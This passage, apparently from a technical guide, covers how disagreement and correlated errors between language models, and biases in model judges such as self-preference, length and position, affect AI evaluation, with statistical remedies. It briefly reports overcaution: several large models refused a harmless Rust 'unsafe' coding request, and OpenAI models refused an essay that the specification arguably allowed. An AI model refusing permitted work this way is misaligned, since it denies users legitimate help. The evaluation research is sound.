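The target is about five times as likely to be wrong when the peer disagrees with it as when the peer agrees, so the disagreements still contain some information about the target. But someone who kept the same peer for years and treated the disagreement rate as the target's error rate would conclude that the target had stopped improving.

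### A test of disagreement as an error signal

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested two cheap measures of disagreement. One model, the generator, answers a question. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and answer without writing an answer of its own. *Cross-model perplexity* measures how surprising the verifier finds the generator's words:

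perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

A token is a word or part of a word. If the verifier gives every token in the answer a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives each one 1%, the perplexity is 100. *Cross-model entropy* instead measures how widely the verifier spreads its probability across possible tokens at each position, regardless of which token the generator produced. When the verifier puts nearly all its probability on a different token, perplexity is therefore high but entropy is low.

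Gorbett and Jana used seven open models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters. They took questions from MMLU, GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and TriviaQA, which they ran with and without a passage to consult. They report *AUROC*, the chance that a signal is higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

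The table gives averages for pairs in which the verifier was more than five percentage points more accurate than the generator.

| Test | Generator's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy | Whether the two models' answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.586 | 0.749 | 0.628 | 0.756 |
| TriviaQA with passages | 0.719 | 0.679 | 0.759 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA without passages | 0.774 | 0.761 | 0.737 | 0.789 |
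| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.898 |

Comparing the two models' answers worked better than both new measures on all four tests, and by a wide margin on GSM8K. But the new measures use less computation, because reading an answer takes much less than writing one.

The AUROC of cross-model perplexity correlated with the capability gap on TriviaQA with passages (0.63), but hardly at all on MMLU (0.12). Gorbett and Jana suggest that on MMLU, using models from different families matters more than the capability gap because they make different confident errors. Their results give this explanation only limited support, since the two same-family pairs had AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.82 on MMLU, while similarly sized models from different families averaged about 0.78. About a dozen pairs are also too few to rule out a moderate correlation with the gap.

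#### Why this fits the worked example

None of the verifiers was less accurate than its generator, so the study never tested a strong target with a weak peer. Gorbett and Jana list this as a limitation. Their finding on MMLU therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the example in which a capability gap made disagreement nearly useless.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how often the target errs. In the worked example, a peer that errs 30% of the time disagrees with 70% of the target's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. This gives an AUROC of 0.70 whether the target errs 30% of the time or 2%. But the share of disagreements in which the target is wrong falls from 50% to 4.5% only because the target makes fewer errors.

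If the models' errors are independent, the AUROC of a disagreement on yes-or-no questions equals the peer's accuracy. On four-option questions like MMLU's, if wrong answers are also spread evenly among the options, it is 1 − 2q/3, where q is the peer's error rate. Qwen 7B gets 28% of the MMLU questions wrong, so the formula predicts 0.81. In the study, comparing its answers with those of six generators gave an average AUROC of 0.81, although the gaps ranged from 10 to 47 percentage points. Llama 3 8B gets 38% wrong, and both the prediction and the average are 0.75.

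So on MMLU, how well disagreement separated right answers from wrong ones depended on the verifier's accuracy rather than the gap. An evaluator who pays experts to check the disagreements also needs to know how many are the target's errors, which does depend on the target.

### Errors that models share

The calculations so far assume independent errors, but models often learn from similar data and find the same questions hard. If r is the correlation between their errors, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both are wrong as

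both wrong = tq + r√(t(1 − t)q(1 − q))

Suppose both models answer 30% of yes-or-no questions incorrectly and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.4. They are then both wrong on 17.4% of questions, compared with 9% if their errors were independent. They disagree on 25% of questions instead of 42%, and disagreement reveals 42% of the target's errors instead of 70%. A lower disagreement rate can therefore mean more shared errors rather than better answers.

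If the target errs 2% of the time and the peer 30%, the correlation between their errors (r) can't exceed 0.22, because the models can't share more errors than the target makes. At that limit, the peer repeats every one of the target's errors. The models still disagree on 28% of questions, but the target is right on all of them. A correlation of 0.2 between two models this unequal would mean that the peer repeats nearly all of the target's errors, even though 0.2 looks modest.

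#### Correcting agreement for chance and accuracy

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity because accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions. They are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%.

*Error consistency*, a measure from research on image recognition, corrects for this:

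k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. If the two models agree on 90% of the questions, k is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.44, and they share half of their errors. A k of 0 means they agree no more than they would if their errors were independent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Their measure, CAPA, counts only matching answers as agreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar. If two models are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions, their expected agreement by chance is 0.52, with 0.49 from right answers and 0.03 from matching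 wrong ones. If they agree 70% of the time, CAPA is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375.

#### Whether stronger models share more errors

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two difficult sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

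*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the average pair did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 12.7%. Some agreement above random is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but some pairs agreed far more often than any plausible baseline would predict. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

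Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often, while a shared company added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face data, higher accuracy added 5 points, a shared company added 7, and a shared architecture added 8.

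Mistakes in the answer key can produce some of this pattern. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions, every model is marked wrong on those, and the models' errors on the rest are independent. The correlation between two models' errors is then 0.05 if each has a measured error rate of 30%, but 0.49 if each has a measured error rate of 4%, because half of the errors measured at 4% come from the key. This effect probably explains little of the trend that Goel and colleagues found, since they chose tests on which even strong models still made plenty of errors. It matters more for today's best models on older tests.

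Choosing models from different families may do little to reduce the errors they share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana had 15 models assess true and false claims, using classifiers based on the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families rather than the same one cut the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, while the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, that share ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the accuracy of the two models can matter much more than their families.

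### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Correlation also limits what an evaluator gains by adding more models. Take n models with the same error rate p and the same correlation r between the errors of every pair. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows how to calculate the variance of their average vote. Each vote has a variance of p(1 − p), and each pair of votes has a covariance of r × p(1 − p), so the average has a variance of

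p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent votes, it would be p(1 − p)/n. The correlated votes are therefore as precise as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five models with errors correlated at 0.6 count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent models. A hundred would count as only 1.66, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation.

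The formula requires the correlation between errors rather than answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used five models to classify software packages. The number of "yes" votes per package varied about 3.1 times as much as it would have with independent votes, which implies a correlation of 0.52 and an effective number of 1.6. But votes are also correlated when models correctly recognize the same packages. Five perfect models would have a correlation of 1 and an effective number of 1, so this result overstates how much of the agreement comes from shared mistakes.

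Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, directly measured how correlated models' errors are. Nine models from seven families labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent models. The first five would have been equivalent to about 2. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, though fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine chose the same label, it was wrong 9% of the time.

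Repeating a question to one model gives even less independent evidence. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings by the same model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. In 77% of cases, the model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and its usual answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

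#### What the effective number leaves out

A group of models with a higher effective number can still make worse decisions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they counted as only 1.4 independent models. A mixed group of six frontier models and five weaker ones counted as 3.8. A majority vote of the three strong models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a vote of the mixed group.

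Hossain and colleagues also tested whether mistakes in the reference labels could affect their estimates. Reversing up to 10% of the labels raised the average correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they ran this test on weaker models, which were right about 63% of the time. The same labeling mistakes would make up a much larger share of the apparent errors of models that are right 92% of the time, so the figure of 0.56 is less certain.

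Average correlation also doesn't determine how often all the models are wrong at once. Suppose three models each err on half of all questions. On one quarter of the questions all three are wrong, and on each of the other quarters a different model is wrong alone. Any two models are then both wrong on a quarter of the questions, as if their errors were independent, so the formula gives an effective number of 3. If every right answer became wrong and every wrong answer became right, the error rates and correlations would stay the same, but the three models would never all be wrong together.

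Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Every model failed the same 17 questions, or 5.2%, which is more than twice the rate predicted by a statistical model based on pairwise correlations between the models' results. The exact ratio is uncertain with so few questions, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail a question.

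#### When agreement is stronger evidence

Agreement between models is more convincing when a question has many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers answer several tests independently. On 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the four never agreed on a wrong answer. On two multiple-choice tests, they agreed on a wrong answer for 3% of questions from GPQA and 14% from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

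Liu attributes the high rate on MMLU-Pro to its ten-option format, which forces wrong answers to coincide. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPQA has only four options and should produce more coincidences. Particularly tempting wrong options or errors in the answer key could also contribute.

An evaluator can detect some shared errors without an answer key by asking models about opposite claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana use the example of "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share at least one error. How often this happens is a lower bound on their shared error rate. The true rate can be far higher, because the test misses errors when both models are consistent but wrong, as when they accept "larger" and reject "smaller".

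### Using disagreement to find unclear instructions

Zhang and colleagues looked for disagreements between models that could expose problems in a *model specification*, the document that sets out how a developer's models should behave. They generated more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following a user's instructions and giving sound business advice. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them.

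For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote two scales from 0 to 6, one for each value, describing how strongly an answer could favor that value. The researchers placed the twelve answers on both scales, calculated the standard deviation on each, and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. They counted 1.5 or more as high, which requires at least two models to differ by at least three points.

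The next step was to check whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, assessed each answer, and it counted as a failure if the majority found it ambiguous or non-compliant.

| Requests sampled | All five answers pass | All five answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
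| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may be at fault. All five answers broke the rules 4.6 times as often when the OpenAI models disagreed strongly as in the random sample. In a separate comparison, all five did so on 9.7% of requests with high disagreement and 0.7% of those with low disagreement, a 13-fold difference. Disagreement among all twelve models was a weaker signal, perhaps because different companies train their models to follow different rules.

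Some of the failures came from contradictions. For example, under OpenAI's specification, models should assume that users have good intentions but also avoid giving dangerous information. If someone asks for information that could be used for research or to cause harm, both answering and refusing may break a rule. Other failures came from vague wording. The specification requires an objective point of view but doesn't define it precisely enough to apply to questions such as whether to charge different prices in richer and poorer regions. Two models gave opposite advice on that question, and both broke the rule.

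When the models' answers differ but all pass, the specification may allow several answers. In one case, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer forms of self-defense. Both kinds of answer were acceptable under the specification, although the ones with suggestions were clearly more useful.

The evaluators often disagreed too. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1% of the answers, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When one objection was enough to fail an answer, the share of high-disagreement requests on which all five failed rose from 9.7% to 49.4%. The link between disagreement and unclear rules is convincing, but the estimated number of real defects depends heavily on which evaluator applies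 the rules.

Models may also disagree because a weaker one misunderstood the request. But the more capable model isn't always right. When a user asked for code using Rust's "unsafe" types, a normal feature of that programming language, several large models refused, while smaller ones correctly treated the request as harmless.

Shared behavior can also hide a problem with the models' instructions. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues argue that this broke the specification's rule to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion, although the models may have been following its principles on factual accuracy. A search limited to disagreements would have missed this conflict because all the models refused.

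## When the judge is itself a model

A model that acts as judge is a second reference alongside the panel, and replacing it changes the scores. If the targets become much better than the judge at a task, the judge may no longer be able to identify the better of two answers.

### How random errors shrink a lead

Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers with probability q, and its mistakes have nothing to do with which model wrote which answer. The target's answer is truly better in a share w of comparisons. The judge records a win for the target when it is right about one of these comparisons or wrong about one of the others:

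observed win rate = wq + (1 − w)(1 − q) = 0.5 + (2q − 1)(w − 0.5)

If the target gives the better answer 80% of the time (w = 0.80) and the judge picks the better answer 75% of the time (q = 0.75), the target wins 65% of its comparisons, and its 241-point lead looks like 108 points. Even a target that always gave the better answer would win only 75% of its comparisons and appear to lead by 191 points.

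If q is above 0.5 and the same for every target, the targets stay in the right order. But when q is 0.75, the differences between their win rates are half as large as at q = 1, so an evaluator needs about four times as many comparisons to detect them when win rates are near 50%.

The ranking is less reliable if the judge becomes less accurate as the targets improve. This table shows four successive models, all compared with the same anchor.

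| Model | Truly better than the anchor | True lead | Judge is right | Observed win rate | Observed lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 147 | 95% | 68% | 131 |
| Second | 80% | 241 | 80% | 68% | 131 |
| Third | 90% | 382 | 72.5% | 68% | 131 |
| Fourth | 95% | 512 | 70% | 68% | 131 |

The models gain 365 points, but the leaderboard shows a plateau. If the judge were right about the fourth model only 65% of the time, that model would win 63.5% of its comparisons and appear worse than the first.

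A judge's accuracy doesn't have to fall like this, because the difference between a target's answers and a weak anchor's should often become easier to see as the target improves. The risk is greater when the judge can't check either answer.

#### Evidence that judges fall behind

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three open models as judges, each in three ways. They had two groups of models answer olympiad-style mathematics problems. The older, weaker group solved 17% to 26% of them, and the newer group solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair had one right and one wrong answer from the same model.

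All nine judges trained on the weaker group's answers were less accurate on the stronger group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the stronger group's answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. In the formula above, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 74% would reduce the measured lead by 28 points when the true lead is 241. Some of the drop may come from harder questions, since those are mainly where a strong model gives both right and wrong answers.

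Judges of everyday chat can have the opposite problem and spread the ratings too far apart. Kargi and Salinas had eight open models judge LMArena comparisons between 55 models, then compared the resulting ratings with those from human votes. On average, the judges rated the weakest quarter of the models 61 points below their human ratings and the strongest quarter 40 points above.

This doesn't contradict the formula, because the formula compares a judge with the truth, and human votes are noisy too. Suppose that on every prompt 60% of voters prefer A's answer to B's. The votes give A a lead of 70 points, while a judge that always picks the majority's favorite gives A every win. Kargi and Salinas attribute the stretching to recording every win as 1, however narrow. The judges' errors also depended on the pair. A judge agreed with the human voter 53% of the time when its scores for the two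 answers were nearly equal, and 85% of the time when they differed by more than four points out of ten.

### Errors that favor some models

A judge's consistent preference can reverse a ranking. Suppose A gives the better answer in 55% of its comparisons with B, a lead of 35 points, but B writes longer answers and the judge's preference for length adds 87 points to B's rating. B then appears to lead by 52 points. Adding prompts doesn't correct the ranking and makes it look more certain.

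#### Its own answers and its family's

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked the same eight anonymous answers to medical questions. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families ranked them (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.31). One of the two answers was the judge's own, so this figure combines self-preference with family preference. It probably also overstates how far a judge departs from a neutral one, because the other judges favored their own families' answers, which pushed this family's answers down.

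*Play Favorites* (2025) estimated how much judges favor their own answers after controlling for answer quality. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than quality explained, two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effect was small, but it was about as large as a 0.02 difference in score between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it could decide which of two closely matched models ranks first.

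Kargi and Salinas also found a small and uneven effect. Compared with the other judges, the extra credit a judge gave models from its own family ranged from −0.07 to +0.29 points on a ten-point scale.

#### Length and position

Kargi and Salinas found that even when judges scored two answers almost equally, they still preferred the longer one in 55% to 81% of pairs. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, separated length from quality by building answers from true and false statements, with or without authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. GPT-4o mini chose the wordier of two equally accurate answers every time, although it penalized obvious filler.

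Across fifteen judges, the estimated preference for wordiness was strongest in cheap models such as Llama 3.1 8B and close to zero in GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. Strong models can easily tell whether these simple statements are true, which may keep style from swaying them, so the result is weak evidence of how they judge answers they can't check. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which tested twelve kinds of bias, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still highly susceptible to several.

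Position bias is large but easier to control. Kargi and Salinas tested three judges with the answers in both orders, and the judges chose the first answer 61% to 66% of the time. Swapping the answers reversed 30% to 36% of their decisive verdicts. Using only one order changed the average error in the ratings by about 3 points, but some leading models' ratings moved by more than 100 points. Showing every pair in both orders removes most of this bias.

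### Why more comparisons cannot separate quality from bias

The obvious remedy for length bias is to add a term for length to the Bradley–Terry formula and remove its effect. In the version that Xu, Zeng and colleagues study, the log-odds that answer a beats answer b are

θa − θb + c(xa − xb) + κ

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is a feature such as length, c is the judge's preference for that feature, and κ is its preference for the answer shown first.

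Suppose a long answer (x = 1) beats a short one (x = 0) 73% of the time after averaging over position, which means log-odds of 1. The long answer may be one unit better (c = 0), equally good (c = 1), or one unit worse (c = 2). Adding δ × x to every answer's quality and subtracting δ from c leaves every prediction unchanged for any δ, so c is not *identifiable*. When the researchers collected 26 times as many comparisons, the data still contained no information about c. The position effect κ, however, can be measured because an evaluator can show the same two answers in both orders.

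The software still prints a corrected rating because it includes a *prior*, an assumption made before seeing the data. The usual prior treats quality and length as unrelated. This was true of the artificial answers. For five biased but otherwise competent judges, the share of the five best answers identified rose by 20 to 32 percentage points after the correction. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tended to be better, and the correction lowered the share from 52% to 43%.

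Each model on a leaderboard gives answers of different lengths to different prompts, so a statistical fit can estimate how the judge's verdicts change with length. But the fit can't separate bias from the real value of a fuller answer in that change.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues propose two solutions. In one, an evaluator writes the same content in a short and a wordy version and has the judge compare them. Quality cancels out, so the result measures c directly. This works better for wordiness than for family preference, because rewriting an answer in another family's style may change its quality.

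The evaluator can also collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more labels, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but those trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. The rule applied helpful corrections only 34% of the time with ten labels and 59% of the time with forty.

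#### Two marks or three

*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found a similar limit for judges that mark one answer at a time. If the only marks are right and wrong, even a weak judge can rank the models correctly, provided it passes right answers more often than wrong ones and its error rates are the same for every model. A model with more right answers then gets more passes.

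With three marks this no longer holds, even with unlimited data. Suppose poor, medium and good answers are worth 1, 2 and 3 points.

| | Poor | Medium | Good | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, as marked | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.00 |
| Y, as marked | 40% | 15% | 45% | 2.05 |
| X, if the judge marks a quarter of medium answers as poor | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.20 |
| Y, if the judge marks a quarter of medium answers as poor | 35% | 20% | 45% | 2.10 |

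Y is better if the judge is accurate, but X is better if the judge is slightly too strict with medium answers, and the ratings are consistent with both. Vossler and colleagues therefore fit the ratings under several priors about the judge and check whether the ranking changes. If it does, the evaluator needs human labels or a better reason to believe one of the priors.

### How many human labels a judge can save

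Even with two marks, the ranking can be wrong when the judge's error rates differ between models, which happens easily when the judge is weaker than the models it judges. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that these differences can reverse the ranking completely.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers are used as the key. A target that gets those 80 right and 5 more shares the judge's other 15 errors, so it scores 95 against that key. A better target that gets the same 80 right and 15 more shares only 5 errors, so it scores 85. Real models' correct answers don't overlap this neatly, but the order of the ten best models on MMLU changed considerably when Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of that test's questions correctly, supplied the key.

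A few human labels can correct the average. Suppose a judge passes 70% of a target's 10,000 answers. On 200 of them that people have also marked, the judge passes 72% and the people 66%. Subtracting the six-point difference gives an estimate of 64%. This method, *prediction-powered inference*, is right on average however biased the judge is, but its precision depends on how closely the judge's marks follow the human ones. If ρ is the correlation between them, the judge makes each human label worth at most

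1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's marks are correct no more often than the target's answers are, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The most that even an unlimited supply of judge verdicts can do is to halve the number of human labels needed.

For example, suppose a target model is right 90% of the time. If the judge catches all of its errors but also rejects 10 of every 90 right answers, the judge's marks are also correct 90% of the time, but half of its rejections are mistakes. The correlation between the judge's marks and the correct marks is 0.67, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge.

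In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench with pass-or-fail marks, the value stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead raised the value slightly, but not above 2 when the target was stronger than the judge. The limit assumes that the evaluator picks the answers for human marking at random. The limit applies equally to crowdworkers who know less than the target.

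Other methods estimate how often the judge passes good answers and how often it passes bad ones. If it passes 90% of good answers, 30% of bad answers and 70% of all answers, the true share of good answers is (0.70 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 67%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the two rates from a small human-labeled sample and accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the rates into the fit and lets them vary between kinds of answer. An evaluator still has to measure the rates again for each new target, because a judge that catches an old model's mistakes may miss a new one's.

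### Answer keys, rubrics and better instructions

The limit of two doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the target, each human label can be worth up to four. An answer key can give the judge this advantage, since checking a final number against the key takes far less ability than solving the problem. A judge with a key can therefore stay useful after the targets become more capable than the judge, if the key is right and the task has a definite answer.

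Rubrics don't reliably stop model judges from favoring their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* compared rankings made with a rubric to rankings of overall quality made without one. The two rankings agreed on the better answer in 91.5% of pairs and on the best answer 87.1% of the time, but the full order of eight answers matched only 16.1% of the time, so the rubric mostly affected close calls. Seven of the eight judges still clearly favored their own answers without the rubric. Strict true-or-false items don't remove the problem either. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a study by Pombal and colleagues that found judges favored models from their own family in rubric-based evaluation.

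*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested nine strategies for reducing bias on five judges. The best pairing of judge and strategy used a mid-priced model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and still agreed with the reference verdicts only 71.0% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% with the same strategy at about fifteen times the cost. Each test had only a few hundred comparisons, so that gap could be chance, but the result suggests that paying for a stronger judge may gain little on ordinary chat.

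### Testing the remedies

#### Several judges from different families

A panel of judges cancels errors that its members don't share. Models share many errors, as the work on effective numbers showed, and mixing model families doesn't reliably prevent this. Ten open judges in the study by Hossain and colleagues were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and neither family nor prompt style explained the shared errors. In Kohli's test of nine judges, voting could not have corrected the mistakes that all nine made, half of which were sentence pairs wrongly labeled as contradictions.

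An evaluator who uses a panel of judges should treat each pair of answers as one observation. Ten judges and 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes but far fewer than 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. Hossain and colleagues show that counting every vote as independent can change which differences appear significant.

Kargi and Salinas combined their eight judges in three ways. Taking the most common verdict ordered the models slightly better than the average single judge did, with a rank correlation with the human ranking of 0.958 instead of 0.936. But it also stretched the ratings further, raising the average error from 48 to 56 points, because a majority verdict doesn't show how divided the judges were. Averaging the verdicts, so that a six-to-two split counted as three quarters of a win, ordered the models equally well and gave an error of 44 points. Averaging the judges' estimated probabilities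 worked best, with an error of 16 points. Single judges' estimated probabilities gave an average error of 18.5 points, so running eight judges instead of one brought only a modest improvement.

#### Excluding a judge's relatives

Vossler and colleagues don't let a judge mark models from its own family. They prove that the ranking can still be recovered if answers are marked right or wrong, there are at least two judges and four models, and each judge treats all the other models alike.

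Excluding judges from a model's own family can introduce a new error if the remaining marks are simply averaged. Suppose three equally good models from families A, B and C also serve as judges. The judges from A and B give every answer 7, and the judge from C gives every answer 5. The models from A and B then average 6, while the model from C averages 7 because the harsh judge's marks are excluded. The evaluator has to estimate each judge's severity or have judges compare answers, since a judge's severity affects both answers equally.

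Model family is also an imperfect guide to which models a judge will favor. *Who Judges Matters* cites earlier work in which judges favored models that behave like them, so an unrelated model that behaves like the judge may benefit too. Keeping judges from scoring models in their own family is easy and removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it doesn't correct length bias or errors that all the judges share.

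#### Training judges toward their consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, try to correct judges without human labels. Ten models answered 500 Arena-Hard prompts and judged each other. GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the other judges rated it, and GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher. A small neural network measures how similar each answer is to the one the judge itself would give, then adjusts the verdict and the size of the Elo update. The researchers train it to bring every judge's ratings close to the average of all ten.

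On 100 new prompts, disagreement between judges fell by 63.4%, and the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The drop in disagreement is weak evidence of accuracy because the training rewards agreement. The higher correlation is more encouraging, but ten models is a small sample, and a single correlation of 0.65 among ten has a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.91. A plain average of the ten judges would also cancel opposite biases, so the method needs to outperform that average.

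Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, the method may reinforce it. In the simplified model they use to justify the method, each judge's error moves part of the way toward the average error, which stays the same. The method can therefore make a bad judge about as good as the group, but it also makes the best judges somewhat worse and can't make the group less biased.

#### Conformal Elo estimation

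Kargi and Salinas use human votes on older models to correct a judge's ratings of a new one. The judge scores both answers, and a difference of s points counts as a partial win:

share of a win = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

The researchers fit β to human votes on other models. With β at 0.5, a one-point lead counts as 62% of a win and a four-point lead as 88%. Counting wins this way reduced the average rating error from 45.9 points to 17.9 and hardly changed the order of the models. Much of the gain may come from shrinking the scale, because counting every win as 75% did equally well, though the researchers picked that figure after seeing the results. The correction went slightly too far, rating the strongest quarter of the models 24 points too low on average.

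The evaluator then uses *conformal prediction*, which bases the margin of error on the judge's past errors. For each model with a known human rating, the evaluator divides the judge's error by the standard error of the judge-based rating. If about 90% of these ratios are below 2.5, a new model with a standard error of 15 points gets an interval of its judge-based rating plus or minus 37.5 points. In the tests, such intervals contained the human rating 92% to 96% of the time, and typical widths ranged from 74 to 143 points, depending on the judge.

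That margin reflects the uncertainty, but it is too wide to rank leading models, since the top 20 on Arena were recently within about 56 points of each other. The intervals are also only guaranteed to contain the human rating 90% of the time if new models and prompts resemble the old ones. When Kargi and Salinas reused the margins on a newer set of Arena votes, the intervals contained the human rating only 71% of the time, and 82% of the time on French prompts. Recalculating the margins with human ratings from the new data brought coverage back up to about 94%. The method removes the need for human votes on every new model, but someone has to keep collecting votes on some of them.

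### Replacing the judge

Benchmarks that run for years will usually have to change judges, because the models being tested overtake the old judge or its owner withdraws it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that absolute scores would probably change more than comparisons when this happens. Comparisons change too. Gemini 2.5, for example, had very different win rates under two judges.

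A new judge can be as accurate as the old one and still give different verdicts. Singh, Xu and colleagues took judges trained on stronger models' answers and tested them on answers from older, weaker models. The judges' accuracy ranged from 3.3 points below to 2.1 points above that of the ones they would replace. But two judges that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on as many as 40% of comparisons. If the old judge favored long answers and the new one doesn't, some models will drop when the judge is replaced, even though the models are the same.

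To connect the two series, an evaluator can keep answers from models across the whole range of strength and have the new judge rescore them. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Model | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1000 | 980 |
| B | 1100 | 1130 |
| C | 1300 | 1430 |
| D, from the new judge's family | 1200 | 1340 |
| E, released after the change | – | 1580 |

For A, B and C, the new rating is 1.5 times the old one minus 520. Gaps between ratings are therefore 1.5 times as large under the new judge, so adding a constant to the old ratings would not convert them. E's new rating of 1580 converts to 1400 on the old scale, which is 100 points above C. Comparing E's 1580 directly with C's old 1300 would make the gap look like 280 points. D's new rating is 1340, which is 60 points higher than the conversion predicts. The difference may be due to family preference, so the evaluator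 should leave D out of the conversion and investigate.

With real data the points won't fit a line exactly, and every converted rating's margin of error should include the scatter. E is also stronger than any model that both judges have rated, so converting its rating means assuming that the stretch continues above C. Running both judges on new models for a while before the old judge disappears would test that. Simply pooling both judges' verdicts in one fit is a poor substitute, since Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that mixing two judges under a single bias term backfires when their biases differ.

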